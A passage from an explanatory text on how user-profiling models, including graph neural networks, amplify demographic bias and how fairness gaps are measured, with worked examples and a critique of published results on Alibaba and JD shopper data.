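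$$B = 1 - p - (1-p)\,\Phi\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 65% of customers are men and the class averages are one standard deviation apart, the classifier labels about 76% of customers as men. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, it labels about 67% as men. Over-prediction is worst when the embedding contains little information about gender, because the classifier then relies more on the base rate. Over-prediction disappears when each class makes up half of the customers.

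Leino and colleagues also measured the effect on four public datasets, none of them from an online platform. A classifier of this kind over-predicted the larger class by 2 to 12 points. Over-prediction may explain why Yan and colleagues' plain graph network did little better than always guessing the majority gender.

A developer can fix the overall share by moving the cut-off. In the photos with 71.2% men, the model predicted 75.6%. When Wang and Russakovsky chose a cut-off that made the two shares match, amplification on Zhao and colleagues' measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own, much more complicated correction had only reduced it to 0.021. But if the original classifier was as accurate as possible, moving the cut-off makes it less accurate.

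The shop can avoid amplification by using the predicted probabilities without a cut-off. When probabilities are calibrated, a share $p$ of the people with predicted probability $p$ have the trait, so the average probability equals the true share. This holds for a particular group only if the probabilities are calibrated within that group. Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of older and younger customers, and women are 40% of the older ones and 20% of the younger ones. Giving everyone a probability of 0.3 is calibrated for the cluster as a whole, but it hides the age difference.

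Low amplification doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. COMPAS is a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and its developers designed its scores to be calibrated by group. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification between two racial groups at nearly every cut-off, but a large gap in false positive rates at every realistic one.

### Averaging over neighbours

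A graph network can make groups easier to tell apart before any classifier is applied to the vectors, because connected users tend to belong to the same group (homophily).

Take two groups of equal size and one number from each user's vector. Its average is $+\mu$ in one group and $-\mu$ in the other, and its standard deviation within each group is $\sigma$. Each user has $d$ neighbours, a share $h$ of whom belong to the user's own group. If the network replaces the user's number with the neighbours' average, the expected result for someone in the first group is

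$$h\mu + (1-h)(-\mu) = (2h-1)\mu$$

The gap between the group averages therefore shrinks by a factor of $2h-1$. But the average of $d$ independent numbers also varies less than a single one, so the standard deviation falls to about $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Measured in standard deviations, the separation between the groups changes by a factor of

$$(2h-1)\sqrt{d}$$

With 25 neighbours, the factor is $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ at $h = 0.7$, so separation doubles, and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ at $h = 0.55$, so separation halves. Separation stays the same at $h = 0.6$ for 25 neighbours and at $h = 0.55$ for 100. Averaging can therefore expose a popular user's group even when homophily is slight.

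Suppose the two groups' averages on a feature start 0.4 standard deviations apart. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 58% of the time, and the share it labels positive is 16 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. After averaging with $h = 0.7$ and $d = 25$, accuracy rises to about 66% and the gap grows to about 31 points.

The formula assumes that the group averages differ little compared with the variation between individuals. If they differ a lot, the exact mix of groups among a user's neighbours adds noticeable variation, and the separation between groups grows less. The formula also assumes that neighbours are independent apart from their group, but friends tend to share tastes for other reasons too. If every pair of a user's neighbours had a within-group correlation of 0.05, the factor of 2 would fall to about 1.35.

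Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, proved the two underlying results, the smaller gap and the smaller variance, for random graphs with two groups. They presented averaging as a benefit because it helps a classifier identify its target classes. Averaging becomes a fairness problem when the classes are demographic groups and the network has a different purpose. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, studied this case and derived a sufficient condition for averaging to increase group information. For large groups of equal size, the condition is essentially $(2h-1)\sqrt{d} > 1$. Their proof concerns an upper limit on the information rather than the information itself.

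Real networks can be far above the break-even point. Jiang and colleagues report that about 95% of connections join people from the same region in two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network. In a network of NBA players, 72% join two American players or two foreign ones. Some of these connections would occur by chance, because people in a large group often meet each other. Given the group sizes, random connections would produce shares of about 54% and 59% in the Pokec samples and 61% in the NBA network, so the players' homophily is much weaker than it looks.

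*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) measured the effect on the same data. It predicted which field Pokec users worked in and whether NBA players earned more than the median salary, first from personal features alone and then with a graph network. The gaps below are in percentage points, between the two regions for Pokec users and between American and foreign players for the NBA.

| Data | Accuracy, without → with graph | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in recall |
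|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec, first sample | 65.3% → 70.2% | 3.8 → 9.9 | 2.2 → 9.1 |
| Pokec, second sample | 63.1% → 70.5% | 3.3 → 9.6 | 7.1 → 12.8 |
| NBA players | 63.6% → 71.2% | 6.0 → 7.9 | 6.1 → 17.8 |

The gaps in positive predictions more than doubled on Pokec. For the 403 basketball players, the increase was too small to be clear given the variation between training runs. This is good evidence from real users that a graph can widen group gaps, but it compares one model with another, so if people in the two regions do work in different fields, part of the increase may be a true difference that the first model missed. Such a difference is less likely to explain the wider gaps in recall, because recall counts only people who truly belong to the positive class.

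Whether averaging widens a gap also depends on the type of prediction. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) showed in *FairProp* that when a model's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, only the distance between the groups' average vectors limits the gap in their average predictions. With fixed weights, averaging over neighbours would shrink the gap in scores, but applying a cut-off to those scores could widen the gap in labels. In practice, training often increases the weights to compensate. Kariotakis and Konar go on to change the averaging step itself, as do Jiang and colleagues.

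*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) argues that the share of same-group neighbours doesn't capture everything about a graph. How a model uses the graph's edges also matters. In *Recent Advances in Fairness Analysis of User Profiling Approaches in E-Commerce*, Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2023) concluded that CatGCN amplifies discrimination by modelling users' local interactions.

### Scarce data

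Models often know little about a user, and they fill the gap with what is typical of everyone else. Suppose 30% of all clicks in Ana's shop go to products that women favour. After Ana has clicked $n$ times, with a share $\bar{x}$ of clicks on such products, a standard estimate of her long-run share is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{n\bar{x} + k m}{n + k}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average of 30%, and $k$ sets how strongly the formula pulls the estimate towards it. With $k = 10$, the estimate for Ana is 47% after four such clicks out of five, and 75% after 72 out of 90. The share of such clicks is 80% in both cases, but a cut-off of 50% would label her a man after five clicks and a woman after 90. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. Matrix factorisation usually has a similar effect, because it penalises large numbers in a user's vector and a short history provides little evidence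 to outweigh the penalty.

With a well-chosen $k$, shrinkage lowers the average error, but the remaining errors fall mainly on people who differ from the majority and have short histories. If women are newer to the shop than men, the shop will mistake more of them for men even if their tastes are just as distinctive. This follows from the formula. Shrinkage also makes the groups' vectors more alike, so the exaggeration appears only in the labels.

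Small groups face a related problem during training, even when their members have long histories. A model learns by reducing its total error, and most of that error comes from the majority. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that if the minority contributes little enough to the total, every solution for the full data has a "stereotypical predictor" nearby, which ignores the minority entirely. Training tends to approach this predictor first and then slow down, because the remaining error is small on average.

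In one experiment with images, the minority made up about 3% of the data. The weights of the stereotypical and full solutions differed by only 0.6%, but it took another 469 passes through the data to train the model from the first to the second. A developer who watches only overall accuracy could easily stop training before then.

Longer training doesn't always reduce amplification. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and finds that stopping training earlier or tuning the penalty can help. A model can fit a small group poorly at first and later fit accidental patterns in the group's few examples, so a developer has to track that group's errors throughout training.

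A model trained on too little data can over-predict one class even when both classes are equally common. In simulations by Leino and colleagues, up to 256 weak features all pointed towards the same class. Models trained on 100 to 1,000 examples gave these features too much weight and over-predicted that class, and the effect shrank as the training set grew. User embeddings combine many weak proxies, so classifiers trained on them could have the same problem. If slightly more products appeal to men than to women, a classifier trained on few labelled customers may predict too many men. The effect also occurs outside simulations. In a network that labelled photos of celebrities as "attractive", removing overused features eliminated 95% of the over-prediction.

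### Feedback

A prediction can also change the behaviour that the shop uses to make its next prediction. Suppose the shop labels anyone a man if more than half of their clicks are on hardware. Hardware then makes up 80% of its recommendations to predicted men and 20% of those to predicted women. Without the influence of these recommendations, 40% of Ana's clicks would be on hardware. But she begins by comparing drills, so the shop labels her a man.

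If half of her later clicks follow the recommendations, her share of hardware becomes $0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 60\%$, and the shop has no reason to change her label. With the correct label, her share would have been 30%. In this example, the wrong label persists whenever recommendations account for more than a quarter of her clicks.

The difference between groups can grow in the same way even when every label is correct. Suppose that without recommendations, women would choose hardware 40% of the time and men 60%. With the same recommendations as before, these shares become 30% and 70%, so the gap doubles from 20 to 40 points. If hardware instead made up 40% of the shop's recommendations to women and 60% of those to men, the gap would stay at 20 points. Feedback therefore amplifies a difference only when the recommendations are more one-sided than people's own choices.

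*Crank up the volume* (2019) compared the films that 278 women and 981 men had rated with the films that several algorithms recommended to them. Some algorithms exaggerated the groups' preferences for action or romance, while others weakened them. One method that compares users with each other amplified preferences more for men, while one that compares films affected women more. The study used real people's ratings but covered only one round of recommendations.

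*Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (2018) used synthetic users to examine what happens when a recommender runs repeatedly and its output feeds back into the data, so those results depend on how the simulation assumes people respond. A live service has real responses, but Ana's log looks just like that of a customer who prefers hardware. To tell the two apart, the shop would have to show some randomly chosen customers recommendations that don't depend on predicted gender, and see what they click.

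## How fairness is measured when a demographic trait is predicted

A fairness criterion requires a particular rate to be the same in every group, and researchers report the difference between the groups' rates as a gap. Different criteria use different rates, so a model can satisfy one and badly fail another.

### Six criteria on one table

Suppose Ana's shop predicts the gender of 1,000 younger and 1,000 older customers. Gender is the target trait and age is the audit attribute.

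| | Predicted woman | Predicted man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Younger women** | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| **Younger men** | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| **Older women** | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| **Older men** | 70 | 430 | 500 |

Let $A$ be a customer's age group, $T$ their true gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) and $\hat{T}$ their predicted gender. In age group $a$, $FP_a$ is the number of men the model classifies as women, and $FN_a$ is the number of women it classifies as men.

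| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $P(\hat{T}=1 \mid A=a)$ | 42% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{T}=1 \mid T=1, A=a)$ | 90% | 70% |
| Equalised odds | The rate above and $P(\hat{T}=1 \mid T=0, A=a)$ | 90% and 10% | 70% and 14% |
| Overall accuracy equality | $P(\hat{T}=T \mid A=a)$ | 90% | 78% |
| Treatment equality | $FP_a / FN_a$ | 1.5 | 0.47 |

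The model satisfies statistical parity exactly, because it labels 42% of each age group as women. This criterion detects unequal access to whatever depends on the prediction. If the shop gives a discount to customers the model labels as women, younger and older customers get it equally often. But the criterion ignores customers' true gender. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a model can satisfy it by picking the right people in one group and the wrong people in another, which can easily happen when there is little training data on the second group. A perfectly accurate model would violate statistical parity here, because it would label 40% of the younger customers and 50% of the older ones as women.

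Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, two criteria that a perfect model satisfies. Equal opportunity compares recall, so it reflects how often people miss out on something meant for them. If the shop tells customers it predicts are women about a health screening, 10% of younger women and 30% of older women won't hear about it. Equalised odds also compares false positive rates, which reflect how often people get something that wasn't meant for them.

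Equal opportunity depends on which class counts as positive. Hardt and colleagues had in mind predictions where one outcome is clearly advantageous, such as repaying a loan, but in gender prediction neither class is. If the shop treats "man" as the positive class, recall is 90% for younger men and 86% for older men, so the gap falls from 20 points to 4 although the predictions are the same. Equalised odds avoids this problem because it covers both classes.

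Overall accuracy equality compares how often the model gets people wrong, in either direction, across groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) notes that few people use it, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The paper also defines treatment equality, which compares the ratio of one kind of error to the other. Among younger customers, the shop's model mistakes 60 men for women and 40 women for men. Among older customers, it mistakes 70 men for women and 150 women for men. But the ratio doesn't depend on how many errors there are, so a group with one error of each kind and a group with 200 of each both have a ratio of 1.

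Papers also use these names for different quantities, so their scores are comparable only if the formulas match. In Purificato's thesis, overall accuracy equality adds up the recall for each class, which gives 1.80 for younger customers and 1.56 for older ones, a gap of 0.24 that is twice the gap in ordinary accuracy. For treatment equality, the thesis divides error rates rather than error counts, so the younger customers' ratio is 1.0 instead of 1.5. The 2023 paper by Purificato and colleagues has a plus sign in its formula for the accuracy gap where the thesis correctly has a minus.

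Calibration, the sixth criterion, applies to predicted probabilities. If $S$ is the probability that the model gives a customer of being a woman, calibration within groups requires

$$P(T=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.85 to everyone it labels a woman and 0.16 to everyone it labels a man. Across all 2,000 customers these values are right, since 710 of the 840 predicted women and 190 of the 1,160 predicted men are women. But 0.16 is wrong within each age group, because 7% of the younger customers who get it and 26% of the older ones are women. Poor calibration harms people through decisions and statistics that rely on the probabilities. An analyst who added up the probabilities in each age group would estimate 450 women in both, but the true numbers are 400 younger women and 500 older women.

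A weaker criterion, which *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls predictive value parity, compares how often each predicted label is correct in each group. The label "woman" is correct for 86% of the younger customers who get it and 83% of the older ones, while the label "man" is correct for 93% of the younger and 74% of the older. An auditor who checks precision only for "woman" could miss the larger gap. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't equalise both the precision of each label and the error rates.

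All six criteria use only the true trait, the prediction (or score) and the group, so outside auditors can calculate them without access to the embedding or the classifier. Two models with the same table of these values therefore get the same results, even if one relies on a stereotype and the other has too little data on older women.

### When the trait also defines the groups

If the shop compares women with men instead of younger with older customers, everyone in a group has the same true label. Equalised odds and equal opportunity are then undefined because, for example, the false positive rate for women would be zero divided by zero.

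Statistical parity can still be calculated, but the result is misleading. The model labels 79% of all women and 12% of all men as women, a gap of 67 points. A perfect model would have a gap of 100 points, and only a model whose predictions were unrelated to gender would have no gap. Calibration within groups is no more useful, because it would require a predicted probability of 1 for every woman.

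Recall is the useful measure to compare between genders. Gender was predicted correctly for 710 of 900 women (79%) and 970 of 1,100 men (88%). Low recall can harm people personally as well as commercially. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) cites Keyes, who argues that automatic gender assignment can cause psychological harm.

Recall also doesn't require assigning false positives to a group. *FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark for computer vision, uses recall partly for this reason. If a model detects a person where there is none, the false positive has no gender or skin tone to group it by.

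A classifier can have high accuracy but low recall. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) predicted the race of people in six US states from their names and where they lived. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy and precision were between 80% and 90%, but recall was about 30% to 50%. The predicted probabilities of being Black were mostly well calibrated, which means that much of the low recall came from turning them into labels.

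When a trait has more than two classes, a person can be misclassified in more than one way, so an auditor also needs to know which classes the model confuses with which. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) compiled confusion matrices, which show these errors, for five algorithms that infer race, ethnicity or gender from names or faces. The following confusion matrix for age uses invented data.

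| True age | Predicted under 25 | Predicted 25–44 | Predicted 45 or over | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 25** | 300 | 90 | 10 | 75% |
| **25–44** | 100 | 375 | 25 | 75% |
| **45 or over** | 10 | 50 | 40 | 40% |

Recall is lowest for the oldest users. The individual cells also show that the model tends to guess too young, since it classifies 100 users from the middle bracket as under 25 and only 25 as 45 or over. The size of a mistake can matter too. Classifying a 50-year-old as 40 might change which advertisements they see, while classifying them as a teenager could lock them out of part of a service.

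An auditor can also add rows for people the model has no class for, such as non-binary users, and count how many of them get each label.

### Several classes and several groups

Most fairness formulas assume two classes and two groups, which suits few demographic traits. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, extended four criteria to any number of both. For each class $m$ and group $a$, the thesis version of their formulas calculates:

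- **Statistical parity:** $P(\hat{T}=m \mid A=a)$
- **Equal opportunity:** $P(\hat{T}=m \mid T=m, A=a)$
- **Overall accuracy equality:** $\sum_m P(\hat{T}=m \mid T=m, A=a)$
- **Treatment equality:** $\dfrac{P(\hat{T}=m \mid T\neq m, A=a)}{P(\hat{T}\neq m \mid T=m, A=a)}$

The thesis requires each value to be the same "for each class and group". If this is read literally, statistical parity would require a model with three age brackets to put a third of all users in each one, regardless of how many belong there. Comparing the groups one class at a time makes more sense.

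The thesis also treats the equal opportunity formula as an extension of equalised odds. This works for two classes but not for three or more. Hardt and colleagues' general definition requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true class is known, so every cell of the confusion matrix has to match:

$$P(\hat{T}=m \mid T=k, A=a) \text{ is the same in every group, for all } m \text{ and } k$$

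Suppose a model correctly classifies 70 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men aged 25–44, but predicts that the other 30 women are under 25 and the other 30 men are 45 or over. Recall is equal, so the extended formula shows no disparity, even though the model underestimates the age of every woman it misclassifies and overestimates the age of every such man. The general definition would reveal this difference, but it requires checking more numbers. With three age brackets and two genders, there are 18 rates instead of 6.

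Researchers often avoid these extra comparisons by merging classes or groups until only two of each remain. For example, a gender model's recall for women might be 90% at ages 18–24, 70% at 25–34, and 80% in each of two older brackets, with the same number of women in every bracket. Merging the brackets into under 35 and 35 or over gives 80% recall for both groups, which hides the 20-point gap between the two youngest brackets. *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis* found cases like this in real user data.

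### Averages and absolute differences

Many groups produce many gaps, and it is tempting to combine them into one score. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), which audited tools that remove names from medical records, used the average absolute difference between each group's recall and the overall recall:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} \left| \text{recall}_a - \text{recall}_{\text{all}} \right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups. In the age example, overall recall is 71.5%, so the differences are 3.5, 3.5 and 31.5 points, and the average is 12.8. A model with 60% recall for the two younger brackets and 95% for the oldest would also score 12.8, even though it favours older users and the first model fails them.

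An average can also hide one badly treated group. Holistic AI's *Multi-Class Classification*, the documentation for a software package, describes two options, the mean and the maximum gap in prediction rates between groups, and counts scores below 0.1 as fair. Suppose a model labels 50% of the people in each of four groups as women, but only 30% in a fifth. Six of the ten pairs of groups have no gap and four have a gap of 0.2, so the model passes on the mean (0.08) but fails on the maximum (0.2). The maximum is the safer summary, though it doesn't identify the badly treated group.

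Even with only two groups, an absolute difference does not show which one is worse off. Purificato tested two graph networks that predicted the gender of Alibaba shoppers and compared recall between two age groups. The average gap was 0.139 for CatGCN and −0.133 for the network by Yan and colleagues. The gaps are almost the same size, but their opposite signs show that the models disadvantaged different age groups, so a correction that helped one model would make the other worse.

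Absolute differences are also misleading when the true gap is small. Suppose a model has a recall of exactly 80% for both younger and older women, and an auditor tests it on 50 women from each group. Chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 6 points, even over many such audits, because positive and negative gaps can't cancel out once their signs are dropped. The simplest solution is to report every group's rate and the number of people it is based on.

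### Older women and other intersections

Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can hide lower accuracy for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. In the shop's table, accuracy is 78% for older customers and 79% for women, but only 70% for older women. Such comparisons can also hide differences completely. If accuracy were 90% for younger women and older men but 70% for older women and younger men, and all four groups were equally large, accuracy would be 80% for each gender and each age group.

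When gender is the target trait, everyone in an intersectional group defined partly by gender has the same true label. For example, the true label for all older women is "woman," so the auditor can again compare only recall and the kinds of mistakes. If the target were parenthood, older women would include both parents and non-parents, and all six criteria would apply.

Two genders, five age brackets and four ethnic groups make 40 intersections, so an audit of 2,000 people would average 50 in each. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of using one fixed threshold for every gap, because it treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. Kearns and colleagues earlier proposed multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population, which makes small groups easy to overlook. For example, a 30-point gap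 for 2% of users scores 0.6, while a 2-point gap for half of users scores 1.0.

Ferrara and colleagues replace the threshold with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group. For large groups, they use the normal distribution. If there are fewer than 30 positive or negative predictions inside or outside the group, they use a Bayesian method, which starts with a weak assumption about the rates and updates it with the observed counts.

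Some groups are too small for any gap in positive predictions to count as evidence of disadvantage. If a model gives 90% of the population a negative prediction, Ferrara and colleagues' test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them get a negative prediction. If the model gives 50% of the population a negative prediction, the test can detect a disadvantage in a group of 10, but only if at least nine of them get a negative prediction.

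### How many people a gap rests on

A group's error rate is an estimate, and small groups make it a poor one. For a measured recall $\hat{r}$ among $n$ people, a rough 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{r} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n}}$$

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers, including 212 people in India who also shared their search and video histories. Only 38 of the 212 were women, and only 18 were aged 45 or over. If a model correctly identified 19 of the 38 women, its recall would be 0.50, with an interval from about 0.34 to 0.66, so it could be missing anywhere from a third to two thirds of all women.

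If the model identified none of the 18 older people, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. A better method finds the highest true recall, $r$, that would still leave a 5% chance of no correct answers. Solving $(1-r)^{18} = 0.05$ gives $r \approx 0.15$, so the result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from zero to about one in seven.

The gap between two groups' rates is less certain than either rate. In the shop's table, the 20-point gap in recall, based on 400 younger and 500 older women, has an interval of about 15 to 25 points. With a tenth as many people and the same rates, the interval would be about 4 to 36 points. The two groups' separate intervals would then overlap, at 81–99% and 57–83%, even though the interval for the gap excludes zero. An auditor should therefore calculate the interval for the gap instead of checking whether the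 separate intervals overlap.

Auditors can also calculate beforehand how many people they need. A standard test needs about 290 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70% recall. Men don't count towards this number, so an audit of thousands of users can still include too few older women.

Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a completely fair model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. *In the Name of Fairness* used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. This makes false alarms rarer but real gaps harder to detect.

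Repeating the training can show that a model consistently treats groups in a dataset differently, but testing on more people is needed to show whether it would treat other members of those groups the same way. Purificato ran each fairness experiment 40 times and tested whether the groups' results differed significantly. The analysis listed one of the seven Alibaba age groups as advantaged on some measures, although that group contained only about 0.01% of the 166,958 users, or roughly 17 people.

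A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that a model is fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating groups that are too small to test as unresolved, and reporting their raw gaps, intervals and sizes alongside the smallest gap the audit could have detected. An auditor can then collect more data, combine similar groups or examine how the model makes its predictions. According to *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026), most methods that account for uncertainty still provide no guidance on when to fix a model, keep monitoring it or gather more evidence.

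### Errors in the labels

Confidence intervals account for having too few people, but not for wrong labels. Suppose a share $e$ of the people recorded as women are really men. If these errors have nothing to do with how the model classifies people, the measured recall is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\,r + e f$$

where $r$ is the true recall for women and $f$ is the share of men whom the model takes for women. The model gets the blame for correctly recognising men whose records are wrong.

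Label errors can create a gap in measured recall where none exists. For example, a classifier might have a true recall of 80% for both younger and older women and a false positive rate of 10%. If 20% of the records labeled as older women belong to men, measured recall is 80% for younger women and 66% for older women. Label errors can also hide a real gap. If true recall is 90% for younger women and 70% for older women, but a quarter of the records labeled as younger women belong to men, measured recall is 70% for both. More data with the same label errors would make both wrong results look more certain.

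The formula fails when the model copies mistakes in the labels. For example, the records might list 30 out of 100 older women as men. If the model also labels those 30 as men and gets the other 70 right, its measured recall for older women is 100%, but its true recall is 70%.

Random errors in the audit attribute have a more predictable effect, because mixing the groups makes them look more alike. If 20% of the people recorded in each of two age groups belong to the other, a true recall gap of 20 points shrinks to 12, assuming that recall within each true group does not depend on which group its members are recorded in.

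Auditors can check the labels by asking a random sample of people from each group. If that isn't possible, they can calculate how much label error would explain a gap. For the shop's 20-point gap to disappear, about 26% of the older customers recorded as women would have to be men, assuming the other records are correct and the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors. If customers stated their own gender, that seems unlikely, so most of the gap is probably real.

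## Error gaps in models of shopping and social media users

In 2022, Purificato and colleagues published their first tests of whether two graph neural networks predict gender equally well for online shoppers of different ages. Researchers had previously ranked such networks almost entirely by accuracy. Purificato's thesis later extended the work to other traits and more groups.

### Predicting shoppers' gender

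The study used 166,958 shoppers from Alibaba's Taobao platform and 38,322 from the Chinese retailer JD. One network, CatGCN, describes shoppers by the types of product they clicked on and links people who clicked on the same items. The other, RHGN by Yan and colleagues, links shoppers to the products themselves. Both networks predicted gender, and the study audited them for bias between two age groups, which the researchers formed by merging the original age brackets.

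They trained and tested each network ten times on each dataset. In the results below, the ± figures show the spread across runs, and the gaps are absolute differences between the two age groups, in percentage points.

| | Alibaba, CatGCN | Alibaba, RHGN | JD, CatGCN | JD, RHGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.7 ± 1.7% | 81.2 ± 0.5% | 72.1 ± 0.7% | 73.5 ± 0.5% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger gender | 74.7% | 74.7% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
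| Gap in positive predictions | 4.6 ± 1.9 | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 3.3 ± 1.3 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Gap in recall | 14.7 ± 8.0 | 13.3 ± 8.6 | 5.0 ± 1.7 | 4.1 ± 1.7 |

Neither network was very good at predicting gender. On both datasets, RHGN made about 26% fewer errors than always guessing the more common gender would, while CatGCN made 16% fewer on Alibaba and 22% fewer on JD. But CatGCN had the higher AUC on both datasets (0.714 against 0.681 on Alibaba), so some of RHGN's accuracy may come from favouring the more common gender.

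Purificato concluded that RHGN is fairer than CatGCN, but that neither is fair without correction. The results support the first claim for positive predictions, where the difference between the networks is large compared with the spread across runs, but not for recall. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 1.4-point difference between the networks' recall gaps on Alibaba has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The difference on JD is also too small to be conclusive.

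It's also uncertain why RHGN did better on positive predictions. Purificato and colleagues credit its ability to model several kinds of interaction, but RHGN still had the smaller gap on JD, where they kept only clicks. The networks differ in many other ways, so they would have had to change one part of a network at a time to identify the cause.

On the Alibaba data, RHGN gave the positive label to almost the same share of both age groups, yet its recall differed by 13.3 points. This is partly because only 25.3% of the shoppers belong to the positive class. If that share is the same in both age groups, the recall gap changes the share of positive predictions by only about 3.4 points. An opposite gap of 4.5 points in the false positive rate, which applies to the other three quarters of shoppers, would cancel that change.

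A model can favour different groups on the two measures. On Alibaba, CatGCN gave the positive label more often to one age group, by 4.5 points, but had higher recall for the other. RHGN had the same conflict with the groups reversed. On JD, both networks had higher recall for the same age group, by 5.2 points for CatGCN and 4.2 for RHGN. Switching networks therefore doesn't always change which group is worse off, so a developer has to check each combination of model and data.

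The thesis doesn't give enough information to identify the disadvantaged shoppers. Purificato doesn't state which gender is the positive class or what ages the numbered Alibaba brackets stand for, and it's unclear which of JD's two merged age groups is younger. The 13-point gap could affect young men, older women or another combination, so a shop couldn't use it to decide whom to help.

### How merging groups and classes hides errors

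Purificato also used the seven original Alibaba age groups to show how merging groups can hide differences between them. RHGN gave a positive prediction to 81% of one group, but to 88.7% of the merged group that contained it. These figures are almost certainly predictions of spending, although the thesis presents them as gender predictions. Under the stated gender coding, only a quarter of shoppers belong to the positive class. The figures are also nearly identical to later results in the thesis for predicting who is a medium or high spender, which 67.5% of shoppers are.

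The following table combines these rates with the recall figures from the later experiment.

| Age group | Share of shoppers | Predicted medium or high spender | Recall for medium and high spenders | Recall for low spenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 81% | 87% | 26% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 91% | 94% | 18% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 91% | 94% | 19% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 92% | 94% | 14% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 89% | 90% | 18% |
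| 5 | 4.5% | 72% | 84% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 78% | 85% | 39% |

Purificato merged groups 0 to 3 and groups 4 to 6, and reported rates of 88.7% and 79.7%. These are simple averages of the groups' rates, so the 17 or so people in group 6 count as much as the 51,000 in group 4. Weighting every shopper equally gives rates of about 88.0% and 86.8%, which reduces the gap between the merged groups from 9 points to about 1. The original groups' rates range from 72% to 92%, so merging hides even more of the differences between them than the thesis suggests.

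A group may have a low rate of positive predictions because it contains fewer big spenders, so recall is better evidence of whether the model serves that group badly. RHGN missed more of the medium and high spenders in groups 0 and 5, but it also correctly identified more of their low spenders. Which group is worse off therefore depends on how the shop uses the predictions. If it sends premium offers to predicted medium and high spenders, the actual medium and high spenders in group 5 are among the most likely to miss out. If it sends discounts to predicted low spenders, the low spenders in group 3 are the most likely to miss out, because the model identifies only 14% of them.

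The thesis repeated the comparison between merged and original age groups on four datasets. The networks predicted spending in the Alibaba and JD datasets, field of work for users of the Slovak social network Pokec, and salary for NBA players. With two networks and four fairness measures, there were 32 comparisons. Fifteen showed no significant difference between the two merged age groups, but in 14 of those, at least one of the original groups stood out when they were compared separately. Some of these gaps may be small or involve very few people.

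Merging groups can also lead to a harmful correction. When CatGCN predicted spending on JD, one merged age group appeared to have an advantage in the balance between false positives and false negatives, but it included an original group with a disadvantage. Purificato points out that a correction designed for the merged groups would make the disadvantaged group's position worse.

Merging the classes of the target trait causes similar problems. In Alibaba, 32.5% of shoppers are low spenders, 60.3% medium and 7.2% high. When RHGN had to distinguish all three levels, it found only 1% to 3% of the high spenders in each age group. Combining medium and high spenders into one class hides this failure, because recall for the combined class is between 84% and 94%. Comparing age groups doesn't reveal it either, because a model that misses nearly all high spenders of every age comes close to satisfying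 equal opportunity for that class.

On JD, merging spending levels hid part of the gap between two age groups. RHGN found 53% of the top spenders in the largest age group, which contains half of the shoppers, but only 33% in another group that contains about a quarter. When the researchers combined the top three of the four spending levels, recall was 77% and 68%, so the gap fell from 20 points to 9.

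The exact size of the JD gap is doubtful, however. Given the share of shoppers at each spending level, the network's published recall figures imply an overall accuracy of at most about 43%, but the thesis reports 57.5%. The recall figures for Alibaba's two merged spending classes also imply a lower accuracy (at most 76%) than the one reported (80.3%). The recall and accuracy figures for Alibaba's three separate classes are consistent, so the finding about high spenders is more reliable.

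Purificato, Boratto and De Luca argue that researchers should measure fairness on the data's original classes and groups. Their results support this for groups large enough to measure.

### Predictions from language

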